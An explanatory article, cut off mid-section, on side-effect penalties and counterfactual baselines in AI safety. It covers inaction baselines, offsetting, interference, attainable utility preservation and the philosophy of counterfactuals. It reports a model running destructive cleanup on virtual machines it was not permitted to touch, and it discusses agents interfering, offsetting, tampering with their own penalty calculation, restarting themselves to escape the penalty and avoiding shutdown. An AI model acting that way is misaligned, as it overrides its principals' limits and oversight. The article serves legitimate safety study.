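# Counterfactual baselines for side-effect penalties, and whether interventions need miracles

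## What a side-effect penalty compares, and why inaction is hard to define

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the world departs from a baseline, the state with which they compare the agent's actual result. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Suppose an agent is rewarded for getting from point A to point B as fast as it can, and a vase stands in the shortest path. The agent walks into the vase and breaks it, but still collects its full reward because the designer never thought to include vases in the reward function. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes models with a greater tendency than their predecessor to go beyond the user's intent, though at low absolute rates. In one case that OpenAI reported from internal use,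 GPT-5.6 Sol had permission to delete three named virtual machines, could not find them, and ran destructive cleanup on three others, which may have destroyed someone's uncommitted work. GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour in a simulation that OpenAI ran over more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a way to limit side effects without listing everything an agent must leave alone. Such lists can be good enough in a narrow setting, but they take a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to complex environments. A strict rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state would prevent it from ever making an omelette, even if its owner wanted one, because a broken egg can't be restored.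 A penalty instead lets the agent weigh the damage against completing the task.

### The penalty formula

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent and its environment in discrete time steps. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $r$ that assigns a number to each pair of state and action, a transition function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state given only the current state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Krakovna and colleagues also assume that one action is a no-op, which has the same effect as the agent being off for one time step.

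At each step the agent then receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes in that state, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state at the same step as $s_{t+1}$. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that deviation weighs against the task.

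Suppose that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each give a deviation of 0.5, that the penalty applies once per breakage, and that $\beta$ is 4, so each penalty is 2. Cutting through the vase saves time worth only 1 unit of reward, so the agent walks around it. The omelette is worth 10, so the agent breaks the eggs. If $\beta$ were 1, the penalty would be 0.5 and the agent would break the vase too. If $\beta$ were 25, the penalty would be 12.5 and the agent would not make the omelette. The formula doesn't distinguish effects the designer intended from those they didn't, so it relies on the task reward being large where damage is necessary and small where damage is merely convenient, and on someone choosing a $\beta$ that puts the penalty between the two. Researchers are still working on how to choose $\beta$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed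 weight with one that adjusts while the agent runs, and offers formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

### Baseline and deviation measure

The formula leaves $s'$ and $d$ open, and a designer can choose them independently. Krakovna and colleagues trace some bad incentives to the baseline and others to the measure. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also include the model the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. Lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. No one wants an agent to be penalized for that, so the comparison has to be limited to effects the agent could to some extent foresee.

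The simplest baseline is the starting-state baseline, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, the penalty also counts changes the agent did not cause, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. This is called interference. For example, if a person eats her lunch, the state with the uneaten lunch is gone for good, so the agent has a reason to stop her from eating. The natural fix is to compare with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing, either since the start (the initial inaction baseline) or only in place of its last action (the stepwise inaction baseline). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a scenario without action as the common choice in this literature, and notes that it is used there to measure impact, while other fields use a similar reference to judge how well an agent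 performs.

As for the deviation measure, three candidates recur. Unreachability asks how hard it would be to get from the actual state to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t), \qquad R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\, \gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}.$$

The reachability $R(x;y)$ is calculated for the policy that gets from $x$ to $y$ best. $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ needs, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor above 0 and at most 1. When $\gamma_r$ is below 1, $R$ gets smaller as the number of steps grows. If $y$ can't be reached from $x$, $R$ is 0 and the penalty is 1, its maximum.

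Relative reachability looks at every state the agent could get to from the baseline and averages how much of that access it has lost:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, goals the agent might have had, and averages how much its ability to pursue them has changed:

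$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

$V_r(s)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from state $s$ onward if $r$ were its goal.

A room with two vases shows how unreachability and relative reachability differ. If we ignore the agent's position, the room has four states: both vases intact, only the left one, only the right one, and neither. With $\gamma_r$ set to 1, only permanent losses count. The baseline is the room with both vases intact, from which the agent could reach all four states. If the agent breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so unreachability is 1 and relative reachability is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, and relative reachability rises to 3/4. Unreachability stays at 1 because the baseline was already out of reach after the first vase broke. Under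 an unreachability penalty, an agent that has broken one vase therefore adds nothing to its penalty by breaking any more.

Relative reachability and attainable utility treat gains differently. If the agent picks up a key to a locked room, it can reach more states than before. The $\max$ in relative reachability truncates this increase to zero, while the absolute value in attainable utility penalizes it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer could instead use the absolute value in relative reachability or the truncation in attainable utility.

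### What "doing nothing" refers to

In a simple simulated environment, the no-op is one of the available actions. Elsewhere, it is less clear what should count as inaction. For a system that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string. They note that a self-driving car about to take a curve would crash if it did nothing, and a penalty that used the crash as its baseline would measure careful steering as a departure from normal. There is a separate difficulty even when everyone agrees on what counts as inaction, because the agent did act and the baseline is a claim about what would have happened if it had not.

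Philosophers call such claims counterfactual conditionals, and whether one is true can depend on context. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) borrows an example from Frank Jackson. Someone at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement can truly say that if she had jumped, she would have died. Because she wants to live, she can also say that if she had jumped, it would only have been because someone had put up a safety net. Both claims cannot hold at once, so context must determine what we hold fixed. The first claim holds fixed the absence of a net, while the second holds fixed her good sense. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* uses "causal counterfactual" only for claims that hold fixed whatever the supposed event does not causally influence. A side-effect penalty seems to need claims of this kind. Even if a warehouse robot would only ever have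 stood still because the warehouse was on fire, the penalty should not use the burnt warehouse as its baseline.

### Setting a variable and observing it

Structural causal models make the difference exact. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that say how its causes and chance fix its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a case with three variables: atmospheric pressure $Z$, a barometer reading $X$ and a storm $Y$. Let $Z = 1$ mean that the pressure is low, $X = 1$ that the barometer reads low, and $Y = 1$ that a storm comes. In a deliberately crude version, chance makes $Z$ equal to 1 on three days in ten, and the other two equations are

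$$X := Z, \qquad Y := Z.$$

The sign $:=$ gives the direction of influence. Pressure moves the needle, and the needle does nothing to the pressure.

Suppose the barometer reads high, $X = 0$. A person who merely looks at it can infer that the pressure is high and no storm is coming, so $P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}0) = 0$. A person who takes off the glass and pushes the needle to "high" learns nothing about the weather. She has performed an intervention, which replaces the equation $X := Z$ with $X = 0$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. The pressure is still low on three days in ten, so $P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}0)) = 0.3$, the same as before she moved the needle. The symbol $do$, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. The same replacement answers a counterfactual about a particular day. If the pressure was low and the storm came,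 we keep $Z = 1$, set $X = 0$ and solve for $Y$, which is still 1, so the storm would have come even if the barometer had read high.

A no-op baseline is an intervention of this kind. When a Markov decision process is read as a causal model, the policy supplies the equations for the agent's actions and the transition function supplies the equations for the states. The designer replaces the policy's equation with the no-op, for one step or for every step, and leaves the transition function alone. Conditioning on inaction instead can give a quite different baseline. Suppose a household robot is rarely off except during power cuts, so the freezer has usually thawed when the robot is off. A designer who conditions on the robot being off will treat thawed food as normal and penalize the robot for food that is still frozen. Setting the robot to "off" leaves the mains supply as it was. *Foundations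 of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing agents' actions much as an insurer prices risks, defines side effects in terms of interventions. An action $a$ bears side effects if the probabilities of the next external state under $do(a)$ differ from those under the no-op in at least one component named in the contract, such as a ledger or a database, and if the agent cannot freely and immediately undo the change.

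Pearl's definition of an intervention doesn't specify what would have to happen in the world to remove an equation or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, whether any actual or even possible cause could do so. This question doesn't arise inside a Markov decision process, because the transition function has an entry for the no-op in every state, including states where the agent's policy would never choose it. But it does arise for a real agent, which runs on a processor subject to the same physical laws as the vase.

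### The determinism puzzle

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the complete state of the world during some early stretch of history, together with the laws, entails everything that happens afterwards. Dorr regards determinism as a live possibility that many physicists and philosophers of physics take seriously. If a robot in such a world moved a crate at noon, that was already settled in the distant past. The problem is to say what would have been the case if the robot had stayed still. Dorr, whose own example is an extra blink, and Gallow both present this problem as a conflict between claims that each look true. For the robot, the claims are these:

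- *Laws*: had the robot stayed still, the actual laws of nature would all have held.
- *Past*: had the robot stayed still, the distant past would have been exactly as it was.
- *Closure*: if certain things would have been true had the robot stayed still, then whatever they jointly entail would have been true as well.
- *Difference*: had the robot stayed still, at least one thing that is actually true would have been false.

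The distant past and the laws jointly entail every actual truth, for instance that the crate moved. Past and Laws imply that both would still have held if the robot had stayed still, so by Closure the crate would still have moved. The same reasoning applies to every other truth, including the truth that the robot did not stay still, so nothing would have been different. This contradicts Difference, so at least one of the four must be false.

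Giving up Difference means accepting that in a deterministic world nothing depends counterfactually on what an agent does. This would make a side-effect penalty useless, because the baseline state would always match the actual state. Every deviation would be zero, and an agent could break every vase in the house without penalty. Some philosophers who think free choice is incompatible with determinism may welcome this result for human decisions. Dorr replies that people reason perfectly well about what would happen if a given domino fell, even in worlds they know to be deterministic and to contain no choosers. Gallow adds that many good scientific explanations rest on facts about counterfactual dependence, so giving up Difference would mean losing those explanations too.

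If Laws is the claim to give up, the counterfactual history contains a miracle, an event that breaks a law of the actual world. A miracle in this sense isn't supernatural, and the law need not be broken in actual history. David Lewis, the philosopher most closely associated with this option, supposed a small, local miracle shortly before the event in question. The moment when the counterfactual history departs from the actual one is the branch point. If the two histories match exactly until then, the counterfactual one has a bump there, an abrupt change that nothing earlier in that history explains. In the robot's case, everything is the same until a moment before noon, including the code and the sensor readings. Then the processor, which would have sent a signal to the motors on those inputs, sends none. Gallow finds it odd to say that our best physics would have been false if someone had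 merely chosen differently.

Giving up Past lets the counterfactual backtrack. The laws stay intact, and the robot stays still because the history leading up to noon is different. Under strict determinism, the differences go back to the initial conditions of the universe. Dorr defends this view. It too has an apparent drawback, since the early universe does not seem to depend on whether a robot moves a crate. It also differs from the safety-net remark at the window, which involves a large and visible change to the recent past. The two camps disagree partly about whether the past could differ in ways too slight to matter.

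That leaves Closure, which Dorr thinks is secure because the cases that cast doubt on it involve impossible suppositions or infinitely many premises, and the puzzle needs neither. Gallow rejects Closure. On his account, the laws and the distant past would each have been the same if the robot had not acted, because its choice influences neither, but it doesn't follow that everything they jointly entail would also have been true. Supposing that the robot had not acted would then require neither a miracle nor a different past. *Special-science counterfactuals* (2022) also looks for an alternative to both, starting from the special sciences, which study the world at a higher level than fundamental physics.

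## Comparing with a world where the agent was never switched on

A starting-state baseline sets $s'_t = s_0$ at every step. Methods for safe exploration, which try to keep an agent from making dangerous mistakes while it is learning, use this baseline when they reward the agent for being able to return to where it began. It requires no counterfactual, because the starting state is already known. It also has some appeal where people have already arranged their environment to suit themselves. Krakovna and colleagues find this assumption in a method by Shah and colleagues.

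The baseline's weakness is interference, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it walks through the dish's square and knocks it off the belt.

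Without a penalty, the agent gains nothing by touching the dish. With a starting-state baseline, once the person eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state where it is uneaten, and both relative reachability and attainable utility penalize the agent for that loss. Since removing the dish takes no extra time, even a tiny $\beta$ is enough to make the agent interfere, and in the simulation it did. The unreachability measure avoids the problem here only because the agent can't restore the starting state on any route, so the penalty is always at its maximum. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also rejects the starting-state baseline because it encourages this kind of interference.

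### Letting chance decide whether the agent runs

The person would have eaten the sushi without the agent, which suggests comparing the actual world with one that never had the agent in it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses as its baseline the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. This baseline has three advantages. Meals and storms that would have happened anyway happen in both worlds, so they add nothing to the penalty. The baseline also doesn't shift as the agent acts, so damage done at step 3 still counts at step 300. Finally, "never switched on" has a fairly clear meaning even for a self-driving car, which has no harmless no-op halfway round a bend but would have been safe in the garage.

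Their AI maximizes $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ is the penalty, and $\mu$ plays the same role as $\beta$. They put an upper bound on $u$ but not on $R$, so that the AI can't offset an enormous impact with an even larger gain.

To make the baseline definite, designers can let a chance event decide whether the AI runs. The signal that switches it on travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If $X$ is the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it is blocked, the baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given $\neg X$. A conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is, so designers can make $X$ almost certain and still have a well-defined baseline. *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Stuart Armstrong, 2015) gives the general method, which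 is to find a random event that the AI cannot influence, make whatever matters depend on it, and define the counterfactual as the other outcome. The event could be a chaotic process, or a past result that someone has recorded but not yet revealed.

If the gas's behavior is truly random, imagining that it blocks the signal avoids the determinism puzzle. The laws and the past allow the gas either to block the signal or to let it through, so a history in which it blocks the signal breaks no law and needs no different past. Laws, Past, Closure and Difference can all be true of that history, because the past and the laws don't entail that the AI came on. The designer doesn't need to imagine a processor that receives its usual inputs and inexplicably sends no signal.

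If determinism is true and the gas is merely chaotic, a blocked signal requires a different past, and conditioning on $\neg X$ is a form of backtracking. But the past might differ only in the arrangement of the gas molecules, which is harmless as long as that arrangement gives the AI no information about anything else that matters.

Randomness also removes the gap between conditioning and intervening. Conditioning on the household robot being off gave a misleading baseline because the same power cut that stopped the robot had thawed the freezer. If nothing connects the gas to the rest of the world except the signal, then for any later variable $V$

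$$P(V \mid \neg X) = P(V \mid do(\neg X)),$$

for the same reason that a randomized drug trial can read the effect of a drug off the difference between its two groups. Armstrong and Levinstein note that someone interested in the causal consequences of $X$ might prefer a counterfactual supposition, and use conditional probability for simplicity. With a well-isolated gas the two agree. If passing lorries shake the apparatus and make a blocked signal more likely, $\neg X$ becomes evidence of traffic and they come apart again.

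### How close the two worlds have to be

Armstrong and Levinstein exclude unforeseeable consequences, like those of the lifted finger, by comparing what one could predict in advance given $X$ with what one could predict given $\neg X$. By this measure, an AI that happens to swing a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits does not have a high impact. Their paper offers several ways to make this comparison.

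The most concrete uses a vast list of variables, millions or billions of them, as varied as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of values these variables take in world $w$, the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|.$$

The AI only estimates the variables' probabilities, so nobody has to measure them. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Designers must leave out anything tied too closely to $X$, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, but they can include a whole county's consumption if the AI's share is small compared with the normal variation.

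Taken literally, the formula can make $R$ tiny even when the AI changes the world a lot. Suppose that given $\neg X$ there are a million equally likely combinations of values, and that the AI moves the world into a different million, again equally likely. The two distributions don't overlap, but no single combination's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so $R$ is one in a million. Half the sum of the absolute differences would be 1, the largest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could work, and a sum of this kind seems to be needed.

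Another option is to measure how much it matters to know whether the AI came on. Take a large set of utility functions $\mathcal{U}$, ideally wide enough to cover whatever people care about, and a large set $\mathcal{F}$ of other facts compatible with both $X$ and $\neg X$. The penalty is the greatest difference that learning $X$ rather than $\neg X$ makes to the expected value of any of these functions, whichever of the other facts one already knows:

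$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\, \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} \big| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S}, X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S}, \neg X) \big|.$$

This is similar to attainable utility, except that it concerns how well the world turns out by each standard rather than how well the agent could do by that standard.

Armstrong and Levinstein also try to define low impact as undetectability. If nobody today could tell from the evidence whether a particular nineteenth-century Londoner had existed, his impact was presumably small. For the AI, they imagine an ideal reasoner who examines a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, a little at a time. The AI estimates the proportion $\rho$ of the data this reasoner would need before the data became more than ten times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other, where the hypotheses are that the AI was switched on and that it wasn't.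 If the AI had remade the world, the reasoner would need very little data. Their formula sets the penalty $R$ equal to $\rho$, which would penalize a harmless AI more than a harmful one. Something like $1 - \rho$ would be needed instead.

They also consider comparing the two distributions in the abstract. The standard measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, doesn't work here because it is infinite whenever one distribution rules out worlds that the other allows. These two distributions always do this, since no world contains both $X$ and $\neg X$.

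All of these penalties can stop the AI from doing anything useful. The mere news that an AI had answered a question might change economic policy or later AI research. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exempt an output channel. Suppose the AI is to send one message $O$. A random source stands by to send a message if the AI stays off, so that $O$ is possible in both worlds, however unlikely. In a likelihood-ratio version of the penalty, the AI then tries to keep down

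$$\mathbb{E}'\left[\frac{P(S \mid X, O, B)}{P(S \mid \neg X, \tilde{O}, B)}\right].$$

Here $S$ is the data from the future slice, $B$ is background knowledge from before the activation, and $\mathbb{E}'$ is the AI's own expectation. $\tilde{O}$ is the same message, stipulated to have come from the random source. Without that stipulation, anyone who saw a coherent message and knew that the gas had blocked the signal would conclude that the AI had been switched on some other way. A ratio near 1 means that, once we know the message, the future contains no further evidence of whether the AI ran.

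The AI can then change the world only through its message, but the penalty does not make that message safe. To reduce that risk, designers can instead condition on an announcement of success. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, a random selector does so if the AI is off, and a year later the designers announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. Given $\neg X$, the chance of good news is 1 in 1,000. The AI must now make the world in which its advice worked resemble the world in which a random pick happened to win.

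### What people would do if the AI failed to start

People in the baseline world would notice that the AI hadn't come on. If a signal with a one-in-a-million chance of failing did fail, the engineers might conclude that everything they believed about their equipment was wrong, or they might just press the button again. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge both possibilities. The second is more serious because the baseline world would then contain the same AI a few minutes later. If the AI would seize power in both worlds, they would end up much alike and the AI would receive almost no penalty.

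The remedy that Armstrong and Levinstein point to for the first reaction adds an ordinary, less reliable gate before the gas. This gate lets the signal through 99% of the time. The gas then blocks it with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, and the engineers can't tell which of the two stopped it. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the chance that the gas was responsible for any given failure is

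$$\frac{0.99\,\varepsilon}{0.01 + 0.99\,\varepsilon} \approx 0.0001.$$

The AI still defines its baseline by the gas, but the engineers will blame the ordinary gate. They expected the gate to fail one time in a hundred, so they have no reason to panic and can plan for the failure, for example by committing not to try again.

This deals with the panic, but one activation in a hundred is lost. A designer who accepts that loss could apparently drop the second gate and let the gas itself block the signal 1% of the time. The method also depends on the engineers' commitment not to try again, and the AI will act on its prediction of what they would do, whatever they have promised. Delaying the next attempt would not help. If the engineers would start an identical AI three months later, each AI could set a device to go off in the fourth month, and the worlds would again end up the same. Starting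 a different AI instead is also unsafe unless it is known to be harmless, because its behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

Paul Christiano, in a comment on Armstrong's post, adds that conditioning on extremely unlikely events can produce strange beliefs, which puts a lower limit on how improbable $\neg X$ can safely be. Suppose the AI is nearly certain that the gas blocks one signal in a million, but gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to some odd theory of physics on which it blocks half of them. If we tell the AI to suppose that the signal was blocked, then by Bayes' rule the odd theory becomes about 50 times as probable as the sensible one. The AI would then be comparing its actions with a world whose physics it gets wrong, and might overlook a disaster that is impossible under the odd theory. If the gas normally blocked one signal in a hundred, the odd theory's probability would only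 rise to about 0.5%. This is another reason to accept a failure rate that people would find unremarkable.

### Whether the AI has the right event in mind

Everything so far assumes that $X$, in the AI's reasoning, refers to the physical signal in the wire. If it refers to something else, the AI may keep close together two worlds that have nothing to do with its activation. Suppose the AI takes $X$ to mean "this program is running because of the noon signal", and arranges for something else to restart it at one o'clock. It might then count itself as a different program, to which the penalty doesn't apply. It seems safer to define the penalty by the signal alone, so that it covers everything that follows from the signal, including restarts and copies.

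Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar worry about the part of the AI that calculates probabilities. If the penalty is defined as the output of "that box over there", the AI can reduce it by tampering with the box. They want an abstract definition instead, but admit that it might not always be clear how the AI is formally defining its own estimates. Randomizing whether the AI is switched on gives the baseline a clear meaning in principle, but doesn't settle how to build that definition into the AI.

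### The no-op version and offsetting

Reinforcement learning researchers usually use an AI that does nothing as the baseline, instead of one that was never switched on. Krakovna and colleagues start from $s_0$ and apply the no-op at every step up to the present, which gives the initial inaction baseline $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$. The difference hardly matters in a simulated grid, but in a hospital corridor people have to walk around a robot that stands still all day, which they wouldn't have to do if it had never been delivered. Armstrong and Levinstein hide their AI in a sealed box for a related reason. They want any visible impact to come from its decisions, not from people knowing it is there.

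With the initial inaction baseline, the agent isn't penalized when the person eats the sushi, because that happens whether or not the agent acts. But if the agent's task is to prevent something, the baseline includes the outcome the designers wanted to avoid. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on the conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

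Suppose that in the baseline the vase breaks at step 4 of a 20-step episode, and that from then on the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step the vase is intact. If the agent leaves the vase in safety, the penalties total 17 by the end, leaving 33 of its one-time reward of 50. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 7, the penalties total 3, leaving 47.

Whether an intact vase is penalized depends on the deviation measure. Relative reachability with $\gamma_r = 1$ and truncation gives no penalty to offset, because an agent with an intact vase can still reach every state that an agent with a broken one can. With discounting, the penalty returns because the broken-vase states are a few steps further away than in the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suggest changing the task reward instead, so that the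 agent earns something in every state where the vase is intact. If that reward is 3 units per step, breaking the vase would lose 3 units to avoid a penalty of 1. The designer then has to describe the task as a lasting condition rather than a single act, which is reasonable to ask but easy to forget.

Offsetting gets more dangerous with time. Naiff and Goel point out that people may have made decisions that depend on something the agent changed long ago, so undoing it could harm them severely. If an agent opened a new water supply and a village grew up around it, shutting off the water would still reduce the penalty under the initial inaction baseline. Some undoing is welcome, such as closing a door one has opened. The undetectability penalty creates a similar incentive if it examines only a single moment fifty years ahead, since an AI could do as it pleased for 49 years and spend the last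 one putting everything back. It would have to restore people's memories and deal with light that had already left the solar system, so this may be too hard even for a very capable AI. Designers could make it harder still by applying the penalty to the whole interval.

### Leaving out tasks that were never going to be possible

Krakovna and colleagues derive a penalty from the reason people mind side effects, which is that they may want to do something else in the same place later. In their 2020 paper, the agent receives an extra reward for remaining able to carry out a future task that it doesn't yet know. Each possible task is to reach some goal state, and all goal states are equally likely. A task is worth $\gamma^n$ if the agent needs $n$ steps to reach the goal from its current state, and nothing if it can't reach the goal. Breaking a vase lowers this reward because no later task can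 use the vase. A reward for being able to return to the starting state is the special case where that return is the only possible future task.

By itself, this brings interference back. Under Krakovna and colleagues' formal definition, an extra reward creates an interference incentive if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy gets more of it than the baseline policy does. They prove that this can happen with just two states, which we can call "uneaten" and "eaten". The baseline policy lets the person eat, which can't be undone. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and leaving aside a constant factor, the agent gets $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$ per step if it keeps the food uneaten, because both states are still available. Once the person has eaten, it gets only 0.5.

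To remove the incentive, they run the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken, and imagine a reference agent setting out from the state this leads to. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal. If the reference agent needs $n'$ steps, then in a deterministic environment the task is worth

$$\gamma^{\max(n, n')} = \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}).$$

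The reference agent arrives after the meal and can never reach "uneaten", so that task is now worth zero whatever the real agent does. Keeping the food from the person earns $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ per step, and letting the person eat earns 0.5. The baseline policy excludes the task that was never going to be achievable but keeps tasks that need an unbroken vase, if the vase would have survived without the agent.

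This works in any deterministic environment because $\max(n, n')$ is never less than $n'$, so no policy can earn more than $\gamma^{n'}$ on any task, and the baseline policy earns exactly that. In these environments the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability, because the shortfall $\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$ equals $\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n, 0)$, the quantity that relative reachability averages. The 2020 method therefore mostly supplies a justification and a proof for a penalty that already existed. The proof doesn't extend to environments with chance events, where the result depends on which of those events the baseline shares with the actual run.

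The baseline policy represents what happens by default, so it need not be safe or good at anything. If the default is bad, the agent is not to blame for it. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of policy to later work. They note that Armstrong and Levinstein's "switched off" is hard to express as a policy in an environment without a no-op action.

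## Comparing with a world where the agent skips only its last action

Offsetting pays under the initial inaction baseline because the agent goes on paying for an old change as long as the change lasts. With the stepwise inaction baseline, it pays for each change once. The comparison is with the state the agent would have reached if it had behaved as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing:

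$$s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}.$$

The number in brackets is the step at which the imagined history branches off. It is always 0 in the initial inaction baseline, but here it increases with each step the agent takes.

The agent gets a reward of 50 for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt. If the change carries a penalty of 1, the agent receives it in the same step as the reward, for a net of 49. One step later, the vase is safe in both worlds because the agent moved it before they branched. That leaves no difference for the agent to offset, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer the stepwise baseline.

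Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, add a reason that concerns other people. They argue that each baseline makes a different assumption about what keeps the world in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes it is the original arrangement of things, the initial inaction baseline assumes it is the processes already under way at the start, and the stepwise baseline assumes it is processes that keep readjusting to what the agent does, as people do. Once a village has grown up around the agent's water supply, the stepwise baseline includes both the village and the water supply, so shutting off the water counts as a new change. The agent can also always avoid a penalty by doing nothing, whatever it did earlier.

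The drawback is that the agent loses its good reasons for undoing things along with the bad ones. If it has left a door open, it gains nothing by closing it, because the door is also open in the next baseline.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues build the stepwise comparison into a penalty they call attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward the agent would collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on pursued $R_i$ as well as it could. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the penalty is

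$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

They divide this by a scale, the sum of the values $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, and subtract the result from the task reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ does the job that $\beta$ did earlier. Because of the division, doubling every auxiliary reward changes nothing.

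Suppose a robot stands in front of a vase and has two auxiliary rewards. The first gives 1 for every step on which the vase holds flowers, and the robot would need three steps to fetch flowers and put them in. The second gives 1 for every step the robot spends on its charger, which is six steps away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth $10 \times 0.9^k$ if it starts after $k$ steps. Doing nothing uses up a step, so the flower reward would then start after four steps and the charger reward after seven. Walking through the vase brings the robot one step closer to the charger but breaks the vase, so it can no longer hold flowers. Stepping aside brings the robot closer to getting flowers into the vase but one step further from the charger.

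| Action | $Q$ for flowers | $Q$ for charger | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6.56 | 4.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 5.31 | 7.09 | 0.63 |
| Step aside | 7.29 | 4.30 | 1.21 | 0.11 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is 0.42 for breaking the vase and 0.07 for stepping aside. If going round takes two extra steps with the same penalty as stepping aside, and so delays a task reward of 1 by two steps, the detour lowers the robot's return by at most about 0.14 (penalties) + 0.19 (delay) = 0.33. This is less than the penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot goes round.

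The penalty for stepping aside comes mostly from the heavy discounting. Turner and colleagues found that low values of $\gamma$ make the penalty for movement large, and that about 0.996 worked best in one of their test environments. At that value, the penalty in the example is less than 0.003 for stepping aside and still 0.34 for breaking the vase. They also found that the agent never finished its task when $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and removes every auxiliary reward, so the penalty equals the whole scale and the agent's net reward is $1 - \lambda$.

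The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and five were enough in their small environments. Their explanation is that the abilities to reach different goals rise and fall together. For example, a broken machine in a factory makes almost anything one might want to do there harder.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses so that it discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose people will switch the agent off if it does nothing. Avoiding shutdown would then improve the agent's prospects under nearly every auxiliary reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

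### Damage that arrives several steps later

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed damage. Suppose a drone drops a vase from a great height, and the vase takes several time steps to land. Just after the release, the drone could still dive and catch it. The drone is almost as able to keep the vase intact as if it had held on, so the penalty is almost zero. From the next step on, the drone does nothing. The vase falls and breaks in both the actual world and the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero.

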